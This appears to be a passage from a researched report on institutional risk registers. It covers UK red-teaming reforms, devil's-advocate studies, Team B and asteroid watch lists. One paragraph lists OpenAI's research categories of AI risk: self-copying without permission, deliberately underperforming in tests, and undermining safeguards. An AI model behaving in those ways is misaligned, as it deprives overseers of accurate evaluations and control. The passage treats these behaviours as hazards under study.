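The UK government agreed in January 2025 that red teams are effective. It promised to use them in its next assessment of emergency capabilities and to set up eight permanent groups of outside experts who could choose their own agendas (UK Government, 2025). It did not promise to recruit the red teams from outside government, and Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* described ministers as non-committal. Colleagues from another department could arguably serve as a red team, since the Ministry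 of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2026) defines red teaming as the independent use of critical thinking techniques.

By July 2026 the British government had used a red team in its National Capabilities Assessment for the first time, according to the Cabinet Office. The team covered all 23 of the country's emergency capabilities. But the assessment measures how well the country could cope with the official worst-case scenarios, so the red team started from the government's own list of hazards. A team with that task can find that a plan is inadequate, but it is poorly placed to notice that a scenario is missing or too mild.

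The eight expert groups come closer to a red-team register because they review the risks themselves. Five were working by July 2025, and the government expected the rest by early 2026. Officials are also reviewing how the national assessment could include several scenarios for each risk, with changes due from 2027. These two reforms relate more directly to missed hazards than the red team does.

A third reform includes a written government response, which a red-team register needs. The UK government plans to have panels of outside experts, with chairs from outside government, examine its plans for the most serious risks by reading documents and interviewing officials. It has promised to publish the panels' conclusions and what it did in response. The panels were supposed to start work in April 2026. That month a member of Parliament asked which plans had received this scrutiny, and Jarvis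 (2026), in *UK Resilience Academy*, could cite only a pilot in December 2025. In July the government was still preparing to launch the full programme.

Scotland has moved at a similar pace. In January 2026, officials were still working with the UK Government to develop red teams, according to the Scottish Government's progress report *UK Covid-19 Inquiry*. By July the Scottish Government had closed five more of the Inquiry's recommendations, but not the one on red teams.

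In 2025 the UK government also planned a wider red-teaming service, led by the Government Office for Science and due in autumn 2026. The Cabinet Office and other departments would call on it case by case, but a department that is confident in a mistaken scenario has little reason to do so.

### Assigned critics and sincere ones

Managers sometimes appoint a devil's advocate, a member who argues against the group's preferred option regardless of their own view. Charles Schwenk (1990) combined experiments on this technique in a meta-analysis, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*. Typically, some participants read an expert's recommendation, others also read a critique of it, and a third group read a complete rival plan based on opposite assumptions. People who read the critique made better decisions than people who read only the recommendation, but people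 who read the rival plan did not consistently do better.

An experiment by David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan (1986) bears more directly on agreement rules because it varied how groups reached decisions. Groups of business students worked on the same case, some by seeking consensus and others by using a devil's advocate or debating opposite plans. Judges rated the consensus groups' recommendations lowest, but members of those groups were happier with one another and accepted their group's decision more readily. Defenders of agreement rules value that acceptance, and the experiment suggests that an institution may have to give up some of it to get a better list of risks.

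A devil's advocate may be a poor substitute for someone who believes the objection. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers (2001) compared groups with a sincere dissenter to groups in which someone played the part in one of three ways. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better solutions than any of the role-players. In a related experiment, Nemeth and other colleagues found that a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held. People may feel they have considered the other side after hearing someone play the part.

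Sincere disagreement can also help groups uncover facts that only one member knows. Stasser and Titus saw no such benefit in their study of imaginary student candidates, but Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) did in a later hidden-profile experiment with groups of three. Groups whose members began with different favourites chose the best candidate more often than groups whose members all began with the same wrong one. This happened even when no member initially preferred the best candidate, so a dissenter can be wrong and still improve the group's decision.

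These experiments favour red teams whose members sincerely expect something the institution doubts. On that evidence, TEPCO in 2008 would have gained more from a tsunami specialist who agreed with the government committee than from an accountant assigned to object. But the researchers scored business plans, ideas and choices between candidates. None tested whether a critic helps a group recognise a real hazard with a probability of one in a thousand, or how many spurious hazards the critic persuades the group to add.

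### When the outsiders all lean the same way

An American experiment in 1976 followed the first steps of a red-team register quite closely. Critics such as the strategist Albert Wohlstetter had argued that American intelligence agencies repeatedly underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would build. George H. W. Bush, then the director of central intelligence, let panels of outsiders, known as Team B, see the same secret evidence as the agencies' analysts and write competing estimates.

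The historian Richard Pipes chaired the panel on Soviet intentions. The organisers had deliberately chosen members who took a darker view of the Soviet threat than the official analysts did, as Anne Hessing Cahn recounts in *Killing Detente* (1998). The panel expected the Soviet Union to build perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it built 235. When the panel found no evidence that the Soviet navy had a new way of detecting submarines, it argued that such a system might exist anyway. Newspapers soon learned of the exercise, and opponents of arms control used its findings for years.

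Team B had the access that many red teams lack, and its members sincerely disagreed with the official view, but the way they were selected was a weakness. A red team made up entirely of alarmed people will produce false entries, while one made up entirely of people officials like will produce few entries that officials had not already thought of. An institution can reduce both problems by asking candidates how likely they think the risks are before appointing them, and choosing people from across the range of estimates.

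Officials who pick outsiders from their own contacts are more likely to get congenial ones. The Government Office for Science keeps a list of experts it can call on in an emergency. UK Government (2026) describes open calls for applications as a longer-term ambition, partly because sorting through applicants would take time and money. That is a reasonable concern for a body that has to assemble experts in days, but a red team that meets every year or two has time for a slower and more open search.

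### Watch lists in practice

JPL's Sentry system is one of the clearest examples of a working watch list. It automatically checks known asteroids for any chance of hitting the Earth in the next 100 years and publishes those that have one, currently more than a thousand. No committee has to agree that an asteroid is dangerous before Sentry lists it. Astronomers first observe it again, which narrows the range of possible orbits and usually rules out an impact. If it does, Sentry removes the asteroid, and JPL adds it to a public list of removed asteroids.

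In December 2004 the estimated chance that the asteroid Apophis would hit Earth reached 2.7 per cent. JPL removed it from its risk list in 2021, after radar measurements ruled out a collision for at least a century. In February 2025 the chance that another asteroid, 2024 YR4, would strike in 2032 rose to about 3 per cent, and within a week or so new observations had reduced it to almost zero. Neither alarm led to anything like the attacks on NASA after the Arctic ozone warning. Publishing a probability and promising more data probably helped, because readers could see from the start that the figure might fall.

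Asteroids suit watch lists unusually well. Astronomers can settle most cases within weeks using a telescope, and they agree on how to calculate an orbit. For a contested hazard, the first action may reveal only that specialists disagree about what the evidence means, and the entry can stay on the list for decades.

AI companies have watch lists for hazards of that kind. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what safeguards they require. Its three "tracked" categories are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. Five "research" categories could also lead to severe harm but do not meet all these criteria. They are nuclear and radiological weapons, AI working alone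 for long periods, AI copying itself without permission, AI deliberately underperforming in tests, and AI undermining its safeguards.

Most of OpenAI's research categories are parts of the disputed risk that people could lose control of AI. Putting them on a second list let OpenAI keep them on record without first settling whether they were real. The first step was to work out how the harm might happen and how to measure it. Anthropic's 2024 policy similarly named cyber operations as an ability the company needed to investigate before it could set a threshold.

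Unlike its tracked categories, OpenAI's research categories did not require safeguards before a release, and the framework did not set a review date for each one. The company alone decided which list a hazard belonged on, and when. The 2025 version dropped persuasion, which OpenAI had tracked since 2023, and the company explained that it would address the hazard through other policies, such as its limits on political campaigning. Critics could dispute that reasoning, which they could not have done if OpenAI had dropped persuasion without explanation.

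### How hazards get stuck

A watch list can lose items even after decision-makers have accepted them, as the Inquiry's account of Britain's flu planning shows. In February 2017, after a large pandemic exercise, a committee of ministers agreed that officials should look at several different kinds of pandemic, at keeping non-essential workers at home, and at more radical ways of controlling the spread of a disease. A new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board drew up its work plan that April and left out all three. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. A consensus requirement did not cause the omission, because the ministers had already accepted the ideas. A rule requiring a written reason for removing any item would have made someone justify leaving them out.

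A review date is useful only if something happens when people miss it. Automatically removing overdue hazards may lose a contested one when its only supporter changes jobs, while keeping them all makes the list grow until nobody reads it. Overdue hazards can instead go to the board, which will not want to see many of them and can ask the owner why the work is late.

A long watch list is less of a problem if readers do not have to see all of it. Sentry can list more than a thousand asteroids because a computer updates them and newspapers report on only the few with unusual odds. A hospital board could similarly receive one page showing the hazards added, removed or promoted since its last meeting, while the full watch list stays with the people doing the checks.

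### Comparing six designs

The table compares red teams and watch lists with the other ways of handling a disputed hazard. The percentages and the numbers of false entries come from the earlier example of a committee of ten.

| Design | Contested hazards kept | False entries | Cost | Who must answer | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 0.01% | Almost none, but more if doubters defer to the rest | Low | Nobody | Good on the arithmetic, poor on real registers |
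| Majority (six of ten) | 17% | Almost none | Low | Nobody | Good on the arithmetic, poor on real registers |
| Low-threshold watch list (one or two of ten) | 95–99% | 8–38 of 95, on a separate list | A few days a year for each entry | Whoever has the first action | Good for asteroids, little for disputed hazards |
| Dissent annex | Those an insider will put in writing | Some, with a label | Low to file, sometimes high to review | The main authors, if the rules require a reply | Several long-running schemes, few measured results |
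| Published distribution | All those the experts are asked about | None refused, but each has a probability | Moderate to high | Nobody, unless an owner is named | Good for sea level, little for registers |
| Red-team register | Can include hazards no insider raised | Depends on who chooses the outsiders | High | The owner of each difference | Weak: related cases and student experiments |

The percentages for unanimity and majority voting apply only to hazards that somebody has already proposed, and so do the watch list and the annex. Only the red-team register gives outsiders the job of proposing hazards that insiders have not thought of. It has the weakest evidence, because the nearest precedents tested spacecraft designs, emergency plans and estimates of Soviet strength, not risk registers.

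An institution can also combine red teams with watch lists. An official who does not believe in a hazard the red team raises, but cannot refute it, could put it on the watch list with a small task and a date. The required response would then take little work, which should reduce resistance to the red team. Officials could also easily list findings and then ignore them, so when the outsiders return, they should be able to see which tasks have been done.
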